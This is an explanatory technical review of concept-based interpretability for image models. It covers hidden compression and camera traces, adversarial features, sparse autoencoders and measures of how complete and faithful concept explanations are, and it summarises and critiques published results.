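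Photographers choose their settings to suit the subject, so these marks are related to what a picture shows. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million captioned web images that still had their camera records. Pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Pictures of weddings and eyewear differed in aperture, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. A network trained to predict labels or captions can therefore reduce its error by detecting these marks, which are simpler patterns than a bird or a kitchen.

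### Reading the traces with a linear probe

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues looked for these marks in 47 image encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025). They compressed, sharpened or resized ImageNet photographs, picking each photograph's setting at random, and trained linear probes on the encoders' output to identify the setting. Because the choice was random, a probe could not predict it from the picture's content, a guarantee that few probe datasets for ordinary concepts offer.

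There were six compression settings, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. Sharpening and resizing had three settings each. The probes exceeded 80% accuracy on all three tasks with some vision-language encoders, the family that includes CLIP. They generally did worst on self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels or captions. It is a little surprising that so much of this information survives, because encoders usually shrink a photograph before processing it. *EXIF as Language* (2023) describes a model that learns camera settings from full-resolution patches because shrinking may destroy low-level detail.

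To study camera settings, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their records, because a camera cannot be randomly assigned to an existing photograph. People photograph different things with different cameras, so a probe could use a picture's content to identify the camera. To limit this, they covered the central 95% of each picture, which left the encoders unable to recognise ImageNet classes, and never put the same photographer's work in both the training and test sets. Probes on every vision-language encoder still identified the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. This evidence is weaker than the result for compression because the remaining border may still show a little sky or grass.

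### Measuring encoding and interference

Stojnić and colleagues measure encoding by the accuracy of such a probe and call this measure *metadata prediction*. A model can encode information without using it, so they separately measure interference, which they call *semantic prediction distraction*, with two tests that Ramos and colleagues devised.

One test classifies a photograph by the labels of the training images whose activations are closest to its own. In one run, the training images of the correct class have the same compression as the test photograph and all the others have a different one. In another run, the wrong classes share its compression and the correct class does not. The pictures show the same things in both runs, so the difference

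Δ = |accuracy when the correct class matches − accuracy when the wrong classes match|

is zero if compression has no influence on which images are closest.

In the other test, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an ordinary digital camera. The task is to match one photograph, the query, with its partner among other pictures. Interference is the difference in success rate between searches where the other pictures come from the query's type of camera and searches where they come from the other type. One encoder's near-perfect success rate dropped below 85% when the other pictures came from the query's type of camera.

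Both tests are deliberately extreme. The traces do the most harm when they correlate with the content of the images. When Ramos and colleagues instead assigned the processing to the training images at random, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal.

### Tying compression to the classes

Stojnić and colleagues argue that encoders become sensitive to these traces because the traces correlate with content in the training data. They measured the link between compression and class with Cramér's *V*, which is 0 for unrelated labels and 1 when one label determines the other. *V* was 0.047 in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version encoded the traces more strongly and showed more interference.

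That comparison alone is weak support. In a finite dataset, *V* is above zero even for unrelated labels. Without a correction, chance alone would give about 0.03 for the smaller dataset and 0.04 for the larger one, so the real links are weaker than the figures suggest. The two datasets also differ in many other ways.

The controlled experiment is much more convincing. Stojnić and colleagues combined 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour to make 22 compression settings, and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 classes. They then recompressed each training image, using its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. At *p* = 0%, compression gives no information about the class. At *p* = 100%, it narrows the class down to about 45 candidates, so the network still needs the image's content to choose among them.

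The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset. At *p* = 0, a probe could barely identify an image's compression. As *p* rose, the probe became more accurate and the interference grew. Probes also became better at identifying resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although the researchers had not tied any of these to the classes. The networks had apparently become sensitive to fine pixel-level detail in general.

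On the original test images, the networks' accuracy fell noticeably when the link was strong but not when it was weak. The network trained at *p* = 0 was exposed to the same range of compression, so poor image quality does not explain the loss. On test images that Stojnić and colleagues had compressed in the same way as the training images, accuracy rose with *p*. An engineer who tests a network only on images from the same source as its training data could therefore see accuracy improve while the network gets worse at recognising objects.

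The network trained at *p* = 0 also encoded compression less than one trained on the original ImageNet, which Stojnić and colleagues take as evidence that ImageNet's natural correlations have an effect. But random recompression may itself train a network to ignore compression, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those correlations.

For camera settings, the researchers made three sets of 6.4 million captioned images and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. The strength of the link between topic and camera settings, measured by *V*, was 0.396, 0.255 or 0.166. Encoders trained on the set with the strongest link had the most interference and were worst at predicting content. The results for encoding were less clear. Selecting images to change the link also changes the mix of pictures somewhat, so this experiment is less well controlled than the compression experiment.

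### Reducing the interference

One remedy is to randomly change the colours of training images, turn some grey and blur some. Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 already train this way, which may be why they are less sensitive. The other remedy adds a linear layer after the trained encoder without changing the encoder itself. A classifier learns to identify the compression from the layer's output. The layer then learns to make that classifier uncertain while keeping the activations close to their original values. These two steps alternate ten times.

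Stojnić and colleagues applied both remedies to a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. Interference is in percentage points.

| Remedy | Probe for compression | Probe for manufacturer | Class accuracy | Interference from compression | Interference from camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
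| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The added layer learned only from compression labels, yet it also reduced the encoding of the manufacturer and the interference from camera type. With both remedies, compression barely affected the class predictions, but a probe could still identify it more often than the 17% expected from guessing.

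Altering the training images also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues link such gains to the weaker traces. Training on grey images probably helps with black-and-white drawings anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the weaker traces.

### A gap in the vocabulary

Linear probes provide the evidence that encoders carry compression traces, so this kind of classifier can detect them. An ordinary audit misses the traces because its list of concepts doesn't include compression, which people are unlikely to think of by looking through the images or asking a language model for concepts.

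Compression is easier to label than most visible concepts once someone thinks of it, because software can save the same photograph at two quality levels without changing the subject or background. Camera settings are harder to label because the analyst needs the original records, and Verdoliva notes that social networks routinely delete them.

Traces missing from the concept list could also distort probes for visible concepts. If an analyst takes striped images from a search engine and negatives from an existing dataset, the two sets may differ in compression as well as in stripes. A probe could then use both differences, and testing it on new images from the same two sources would not reveal the mistake. The analyst could check for this by recompressing some test images and seeing whether the probe's score changes, which takes little work.

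### Frequencies that suffice for a class

Other hidden signals have no record an analyst could consult. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) treated each whole image as a sum of waves and searched for small sets of frequencies that were enough for a network to recognise a class. Their search has six stages and keeps 60% of the remaining frequencies at each, which leaves about 5% (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

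ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary photographs of window screens, but 94% when the photographs contained only the selected frequencies. This was the only class to pass 90%. However, the score counts only pictures of window screens. If the filter makes any photograph look like mesh, the network may label every filtered photograph a window screen, and the 94% would be weak evidence of how it handles complete images.

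Wang and colleagues found that most of these shortcuts correspond to textures, and that they helped on test images that kept the texture of photographs but hurt on cartoons and paintings. A probe for a familiar texture such as "mesh" might therefore detect some of them. An analyst could probe for the exact set of frequencies by using filtered images as positive examples, but would first have to find that set by searching the network's responses.

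### Predictive features behind adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed that such changes can contain information about real classes. They chose a random target class for each training image, changed the image slightly until a network predicted that class, and gave it that label. To a person, the new labels look wrong. Yet new networks trained on this data correctly classified 63.3% of normal test images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 87.9% from a reduced version of ImageNet.

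The altered images might contain a little visible information about the target class. In a stricter version, Ilyas and colleagues gave every image of one class the same wrong label, so that anything visible would lead the new network to the wrong answer. It still reached 43.7% and 64.4% accuracy. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random version with small medical images. Their network was right 59% of the time on nine types of tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% of the time on pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

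A probe that relies on labelled images would have difficulty with these features, because no one can sort images by whether they contain one, either by eye or from camera records. An analyst could instead compare images altered towards "cat" with the same images altered towards other classes, but this would combine every hidden feature the network associates with cats. Near the output, the probe would only detect that the network predicts "cat". *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes hidden features that are entangled with visible patterns from those that are independent artifacts of the dataset. A probe for the visible pattern might respond to an entangled feature, but not to an independent artifact.

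Some adversarial examples may not involve any feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes altered images that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. After ordinary changes such as cropping and small rotations, the network classified about 86% of these images correctly again, while standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time. The single-network alterations seem to exploit quirks of that network rather than a property of the data that a probe could find.

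Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose instead that an attack works by slightly activating many unrelated features whose directions overlap with the target's. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so it remains uncertain how much superposition explains there. If they are right, probes could miss the cause even if every feature involved were an ordinary concept on the analyst's list, because each probe's reading would change only slightly.

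## Finding concepts without a list

Analysts can use unsupervised methods to look for properties that nobody has listed or can sort images by. These methods search a network's activations on unlabelled images for recurring patterns, and the analyst then works out what each pattern means.

### Clusters of image segments

The simplest approach is to group similar pieces of images. Ghorbani and colleagues cut each image in a class into segments, compute the network's activations for each segment, and cluster the segments by those activations. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Each group is a candidate concept, and its segments can serve as positive examples for a CAV.

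Clustering needs no concept labels and doesn't assume that concepts correspond to directions or combine additively, but it does assume that each image segment shows exactly one concept. A segment of red striped cloth has to go in a cluster of red things, striped things or things with red stripes. Segmenting images also works better for finding a concept like "wheel" than for finding the number of wheels, which no single segment shows.

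### Non-negative matrix factorisation

*Non-negative matrix factorisation* lets a piece of an image contain several concepts at once. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, collect square patches from the images that a network assigns to one class. They stack the activations in a matrix *A* with one row per patch, using a layer whose activations are never negative. They then look for two smaller matrices without negative entries that minimise

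½ ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖²

Each column of *W* is a concept vector, and each row of *U* lists how much of each concept a patch contains. The algorithm alternates between solving for *U* with *W* fixed and solving for *W* with *U* fixed. If the vector for water is (2, 0, 1) and the vector for feathers is (0, 3, 1), a patch with activations (4, 3, 3) is two parts water and one part feathers.

This method allows more than one concept per patch but still assumes that concepts are fixed directions that add together. Because the factorisation has no negative values, a concept can raise a unit's activation but never lower it. Analysts also usually ask for only a few concepts (Vitry and colleagues use ten per class), too few to represent the many overlapping directions of superposition.

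### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) allows more directions than the layer has dimensions. It is a small network that rewrites a set of activations **z** as a long list of features **f**, most of them zero, and then rebuilds **z** from the list. In the version that Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, the encoder computes

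**f** = max(0, *W*ₑ(**z** − **b**) + **c**)

and the decoder computes

**ẑ** = *W*ₔ**f** + **b**

where **b** and **c** are learned constants. Each column of *W*ₔ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖**z** − **ẑ**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. A *TopK* SAE drops the second term and keeps only the *k* largest features for each input. A *Matryoshka* SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activations from only the first part of its feature list, at several cut-offs, which pushes general features to the front.

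Overlapping directions limit what the encoder can recover. Suppose its weights are the three directions from the superposition example, which are 120 degrees apart, and it has no constants. It reads a single concept exactly, but when the first two are present it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), the right concepts at half strength. Other weights would not fix this, because to return 1 for the first concept whether or not one of the others is present, the encoder's output for that concept could not depend on the activations at all.

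An SAE needs no labels and doesn't limit the number of concepts, but it still assumes that each concept is a fixed direction, that concepts add together, and that few are active at once. If a layer stores orientation on a circle, the SAE has to divide the circle among several features. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) treat SAE features only as candidate concepts, since one feature may mix several concepts or cover only part of one.

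### Rediscovering labelled objects

Beattie and colleagues tested whether these methods find concepts that people have already labelled. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on DINOv3's activations for patches of ImageNet photographs. DINOv3 is a vision transformer trained without labels. They then used ADE20K's labels to find the single feature that best matched each kind of object. They compared the SAE with other methods, including k-means and a variant of matrix factorisation that allows negative entries in the concept vectors. They also included principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that explain as much variance as possible.

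| Method | Active features per patch | Mean average precision | Objects with a good match |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 256 | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Matrix factorisation | 256 | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| SAE | 379 | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 64 | 0.389 | 57.6% |

A good match means an average precision of at least 0.3. SAEs clearly did best, though they had 16,384 features to match against each object and PCA had only 256 directions. K-means had as many clusters as the SAEs had features and still did worst, so the number of candidates alone doesn't explain the SAEs' lead. Even the best SAE had no good match for 42% of the objects.

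The patches that activate a feature most strongly are a poor guide to these differences. Among the top 16 patches for each matched feature, 79.5% showed the right object for k-means and 74.8% for the plain SAE. An analyst who looked only at top patches, as many do, would have had no reason to prefer the SAE.

The encoder also matters. The same kind of SAE found a good match for only 9.2% of the objects when Beattie and colleagues trained it on Perception Encoder, a model that learns from images and text.

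They then trained SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and compared the features with ten labelled body parts, such as the head and the dorsal fin. About 70% of the parts had a good match. Parts that filled fewer patches matched less well, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a small or rare trait that nobody has catalogued.

Their third test came closer to a real search. Two species of *Heliconius* butterfly have evolved wings so similar that people easily confuse them. For three pairs of lookalike subspecies, the researchers ranked the SAE's features by

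selectivity = 2 |*P* − 0.5|

where *P* is the chance that a random image of one subspecies activates the feature more than a random image of the other. In all three pairs, the top feature matched a trait that biologists already use to tell the two apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing. So did three to five of the top five. One feature even exposed a mislabelled specimen. The ranking used labels for the subspecies but none for wing traits. One of the authors, an expert on these butterflies, judged the matches.

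### Comparison with random directions and original units

SAE features should also do better than untrained directions. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on all 40 layers of DINOv2 and checked whether each feature picked out a natural group of ImageNet classes. For each feature, they found the smallest category in WordNet (a dictionary arranged as a tree) that contained all the classes that activated it, then computed the share of that category's classes that activated the feature. If a category has four kinds of warship and a feature responds to three of them, the feature scores 0.75.

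Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 scored above 0.99. Six of 491,520 random directions did, and none of the 61,440 original units. The groups included whales, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. A feature that responds to a single class automatically scores 1, but 90 features in one late layer scored 1 while responding to several classes.

The lead over random directions is large, though 479 features are only 0.1% of the total. The comparison with the original units is less informative because those units are probably active to some degree for nearly every image, so they could hardly score well whatever they encode. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set stricter requirements in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* and found that vision SAEs provide a basis for sensible hierarchies but that building good ones remains difficult.

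### Checking features against annotations

A single concept may be split between features. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly, and one feature is active on half of them and a second on the other half. Each alone has an F1 score of

2 × 50 / (50 + 100) = 0.67

where 50 is the number of correct detections, and the numbers in brackets are the images flagged and the images with the concept. Together the two features score 1. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, therefore match each annotated concept with up to three features and count it as detected when any of them is active. They also subtract the score of an untrained SAE, because a longer list of features offers more matches by luck.

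Trained SAEs matched the annotations much better than untrained ones on photographs of birds and of everyday scenes, but every SAE did much worse than linear probes trained on the same activations. Some of that gap comes from the test, which records only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. The probes also had labels to learn from.

Klotz and colleagues then used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a plain or spotted breast, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. With TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, matching improved as the SAE grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. The extra features were evidently responding to things that accompany the concept, the same weakness that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found in probes. Klotz and colleagues recommend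 SAEs of moderate size.

### Finding a bias nobody labelled

Vitry and colleagues used matrix factorisation to look for shortcuts. In their main test, the Waterbirds dataset, water birds appear on water and land birds on land in 95% of the training images. A network trained on this data tends to miss a water bird on land because the water is missing, even though the bird's own features are present.

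For each misclassified image, the researchers computed the gradient of the error and moved the activations a step in the direction that would correct the answer. They then checked which concepts appeared or disappeared. The bias score of a concept for a class is

*S* = ½ (*E*₁ + *E*₂)

*E*₁ is the share of missed images from the class in which the step adds the concept, minus the share in which the step removes it. *E*₂ is the share of images wrongly assigned to the class in which the step removes the concept, minus the share in which the step adds it. Concepts that scored above 0.55 consisted mostly of background.

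Removing those concepts from the activations raised accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handled worst from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On photographs of celebrities, where blond hair was correlated with being a woman, the corresponding accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal gave 45.4%, but it varied so much between runs that the rise to 53.8% may be due to chance. The concepts removed mostly concerned the length and shape of hair and correlated only weakly with the gender label.

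The method needs no labels for the bias, but it needs class labels and enough mistakes to learn from. Vitry and colleagues also chose their patch size and the 0.55 threshold on datasets where they knew the bias, then reused the Waterbirds settings for the celebrity images.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts without using the model's mistakes. They train a relative of the SAE that reproduces the computation of a transformer's layers, so its weights show which features feed into which. They flag a feature if it has a strong connection to a class but is rarely active in that class's images. Their examples include bird feeders for hummingbirds and graffiti for freight cars. The flagging is automatic, but someone still has to look at the images to recognize that a feature represents bird feeders.

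### Different runs, different features

If an SAE finds the network's own concepts, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 several times, changing only the random starting point, and the matched directions had a similarity of only about 0.5. They proposed a version that restricts each direction to a weighted average of real data points, and reported that it was much more stable. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that all runs of the new version started from the same k-means centres. Their directions already matched before training, so the match afterwards isn't evidence that different runs converge.

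Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute part of the problem to the encoder, which has to estimate every feature in one pass. In the example with three directions, it returned half the correct strength. Their method has no encoder and instead solves for each image separately:

minimise ½ ‖**z** − *W*ₔ**f** − **b**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ, with every *f*ᵢ ≥ 0

In the example, this gives almost exactly (1, 1, 0) when λ is small.

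Choi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial activations built from known directions. With 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions, an ordinary SAE learned the directions well, but its feature strengths had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Solving for each sample raised this to 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the SAE had not learned the right directions, and solving for each sample hardly changed the correlation (0.16 and 0.17). Training without an encoder from the start gave near-perfect recovery in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, its directions were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average for six kinds of SAE.

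Consistency alone doesn't show that the features are right, since every run could make the same mistake. In the artificial data, though, methods whose results agreed more between runs also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90.

Some of the disagreement may be harmless. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that changed between runs mattered little individually, but as a group covered the same few dimensions each time, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. These unstable features mostly responded to rare surface forms in text, so the result may not apply to images.

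### Scores that do not agree

Researchers often judge SAEs by scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error or how similar the images that most activate a feature are. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several of these scores with a test of whether a feature can be put into words. They cut images into a 4 by 4 grid and had one model write a caption for each cell. A language model read the captions for five images that strongly activated a feature, together with the activations, and proposed a concept. It then used the concept to predict the feature's activation in each cell of ten other images, five of which activated the feature strongly. The test score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations.

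Across 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset, the SAEs reproduced 89–99% of the variance in the activations, but the average score for predicting a feature from its description never exceeded 0.43. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction to what the theory behind SAEs predicts. The score based on top images did not agree with the one based on descriptions.

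That result may be partly due to the SAEs, which were not very sparse. About half of all features were active at once in the basic type, and about a fifth in the TopK type. The captions also lose visual detail, so a low score may be due to the captioner or the language model. Chiaburu and colleagues checked their procedure by comparing the model's scores with those of 16 people, and found a correlation of 0.62. The check covered only two features and 14 images, so the confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

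Klotz and colleagues found a more basic fault in the score based on top images. It hardly changed when they replaced a trained SAE with an untrained one or with random activations, so it is unlikely to agree with a score that does differ between trained and untrained SAEs.

### What activates a feature and what it changes

Even a clear set of top images leaves room for several interpretations. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, describe a feature whose top images show birds with pale tails, often spread or in flight. It could encode the colour of the tail, its prominence or the bird's pose. To find out, they changed the feature's strength and used a decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. If *f* is the feature's activation in a patch and **w** is its direction, the new activations are

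**z**′ = **z** + (γ − 1) *f* **w**

where γ = 2 doubles the feature and γ = 0 removes it. Strengthening this feature made the tail whiter.

Gu and colleagues then tested how well different kinds of evidence explain a feature. They gave the evidence to GPT-5.6-Terra, a model that handles text and images, and asked which of two new pictures activated the feature more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The figures are for DINOv3.

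| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Top and bottom images, altered pictures | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding bottom images, which have low activation, helped much more than adding the altered pictures. The altered pictures improved accuracy in seven of eight tests, by at most 1.8 points. With 5,000 pairs per test, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 0.6 points, so the smallest gains may be noise.

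The interventions were also unreliable. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a patch feature and measured it again, it had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Features of the summary token, which they changed by altering many patch features together, moved as intended 87.0% of the time. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the failures may come from the picture decoder as well as the SAE. Still, an analyst can't assume that strengthening a feature that responds to white tails will produce white tails.

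### The list comes back when features need names

An SAE returns directions and activations, which someone has to turn into concepts. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) does this automatically for CLIP by comparing the SAE's features with the text vectors of a large vocabulary. The vocabulary is still a list, and the nearest entry can be wrong, as it was when Network Dissection labelled a bird unit "pool table". Vitry and colleagues used a classifier with an open vocabulary, but it labelled patches of vegetation "damselfly" as well as "bamboo", and its labels for the sea behind the water birds included "blue whale". They treat the labels only as a rough summary.

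Language models can write longer descriptions, but in all eight of Gu and colleagues' tests, a written description predicted the feature less well than the top images did. The descriptions evidently miss some of what a feature encodes. A feature for JPEG compression would be even harder to describe, because its top images might have nothing visible in common. An analyst who didn't already suspect compression would probably dismiss the feature as noise.

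Using the list of concepts only at the end, to name features, is still an improvement. A probe's results don't show that a concept is missing from the list, whereas an SAE at least gives the analyst a set of images to examine and a feature with no convincing name.

Tests based on known labels can't establish how often features that match no known label are real discoveries. Beattie and colleagues tested whether their SAEs recovered objects, fish parts and wing traits that people had already described, and left the search for unknown traits to future work. Recovering known concepts makes it more plausible that SAEs can find unknown ones, but those may be rarer, subtler or not stored as directions at all.

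Annotations also leave most features unjudged. The bird dataset that Klotz and colleagues used has 312 attributes. With at most three features per attribute, no more than 936 of the 4,096 features in their largest SAEs could have a match. The other 3,160 or more might be meaningless or might be what the analyst is looking for.

### SAEs for unknown concepts, probes for known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that many disappointing results come from using SAEs for the wrong task. Other methods tend to work better when the analyst already knows the concept. In a study they cite of 113 text classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations, which is understandable because an SAE's features can't contain more information than the activations they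 come from. Peng and colleagues say SAEs do better when the analyst is trying to discover the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline.

Their evidence comes mostly from language models, but Klotz and colleagues' results fit the first half of the argument. Olson and colleagues' results are mixed. A linear classifier trained on SAE features from DINOv2 recognised ImageNet's classes slightly better than one trained on the original activations (83.8% against 83.2%). It did much worse on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of those classes (66.3% against 75.2%).

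The second half depends largely on what "unknown" means. Peng and colleagues count a concept as unknown if the analyst can't say beforehand which concept answers the question, even if it is familiar once seen. In this sense, bird feeders are unknown to someone auditing a hummingbird classifier, and so are the fingers that helped a network recognise fish. The vision results give reasonable support for using SAEs and similar methods to find such concepts, but much less support for using them to find concepts that people would not recognise even when shown the images.

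The two kinds of method also work well in sequence. After using an SAE to find a feature that seems to represent bird feeders, an analyst can collect new photographs of hummingbirds with and without feeders, train a probe on them, and check whether adding a feeder changes the classifier's prediction.

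## Measuring what a set of concepts leaves out

Finding the bird feeders improves the list of concepts, but the analyst still doesn't know whether anything else is missing. One way to check is to predict the network's answer using only an image's scores for the listed concepts. If the list covers what the network uses, these predictions should lose little accuracy.

### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a number. They multiply an image's activations by each concept's vector and set low results to zero, which leaves one score per concept. A function *g* rebuilds the activations from these scores, and the rest of the network classifies the rebuilt activations. The *completeness score* is

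η = (*a* − *r*) / (*m* − *r*)

where *a* is the best accuracy that any *g* can achieve, *m* is the network's own accuracy and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose a network with ten classes is right 80% of the time, and the concept scores allow 66%. Then η = (66 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 0.8.

A low score doesn't mean that the listed concepts are unimportant. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present, as when a car signals a turn by having exactly one of its two blinkers on. If the list contains only the left blinker, the best guess is right half the time and η is 0. Adding the right blinker raises η to 1.

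The score can also be high when an important concept is missing. Adebayo and colleagues' network predicted age from a hospital tag that appeared on every pre-puberty X-ray. Bones also change with age, so *g* could probably recover most of the network's predictions from clinical concepts alone, and η would be high even if the set of concepts omitted the tag. Images in which tag and age vary independently would reveal the problem, but only someone who suspected the tag would collect them.

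Accuracy is also a coarse target, because *g* could match the network's accuracy while making different mistakes. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, instead measure incompleteness as the smallest typical difference between the network's outputs and anything one can compute from the concepts. For methods that rebuild the activations, such as sparse autoencoders, they prove that

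incompleteness ≤ output error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error

where *L* limits how much the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. Perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees completeness. Good reconstruction may not be enough, since with *L* = 50, a reconstruction error of 0.1 still allows an output error of 5.

### Why a flexible predictor inflates the score

The definition uses the best possible *g*, and Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units. Such a function can extract a lot of information from meaningless concepts. For example, ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 averages, and 2,048 random directions in that layer are almost certainly linearly independent. The 2,048 readings therefore determine the activations exactly, unless the low readings are set to zero. A suitable *g* can then rebuild the activations, so η is 1. The reconstruction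 error is also zero, so Kůr and colleagues' guarantee holds for these meaningless concepts.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to flexible predictors for another reason. In their view, the function from concepts to output stands for the reasoning a reader of the explanation must do. A reader who sees "stripes, mane, grass" can't apply a million trained weights to reach "zebra".

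### SURF and the random-concept check

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a function with nothing to train. A concept-based explanation of a class usually consists of concept vectors and an importance α for each. SURF predicts the score of class *i* as

*ŷ*ᵢ = Σ*k* α(*i*, *k*) *p*(*i*, *k*)

where *p*(*i*, *k*) is the image's reading for the class's *k*-th concept. The network's last layer already has this form. It multiplies the activations **h** by the class's weights **f**, which is the same as reading **h** along the direction of **f** and multiplying by the length of **f**. An explanation with one concept per class, **f** itself, is therefore perfect.

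SURF compares *ŷ* with the network's output over all classes, in two ways. The first is the average absolute difference between class scores. The second converts both sets of scores to probabilities and computes

½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*ᵢ|

which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The two are complementary, because class scores have no fixed scale and probabilities depend mostly on the top class.

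To test SURF, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose quality they knew. They started with a perfect explanation of a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into about a hundred kinds of object, then randomised the importances of its concepts, then the concepts as well. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step. They compared SURF with Yeh and colleagues' measure and with one from ICE, a concept-discovery method based on matrix factorisation. ICE's measure rebuilds the activations without training anything, but ignores the importances.

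| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues: same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE: same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF: same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF: error in probabilities | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Yeh and colleagues' measure gave random concepts a score of 97.6% and a perfect explanation only 9.0%. Random concepts probably scored so high because images of one class have similar activations near the output, so even random readings differ between classes, and a network with a million weights can learn the differences. The 9.0% must be a failure of training, since the perfect explanation contains everything needed to compute the class scores. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the same network to match the class scores directly, it agreed with the model on about 6% of images for both perfect and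 random concepts.

The middle column is a less neutral test because it penalises bad importances, which don't matter to an analyst who only wants to know whether the listed concepts suffice. But it does show why counting top-class matches is a weak measure. SURF's prediction matched the network's top class 97.5% of the time, while its probabilities overlapped with the network's by only about 14%.

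### How faithful the discovered concepts are

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that find concepts without a list, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Same top class | Error in class scores | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO (singular value decomposition) | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP (Yeh and colleagues) | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.882 |
| CRAFT (matrix factorisation) | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.878 |
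| ICE (matrix factorisation) | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.628 |
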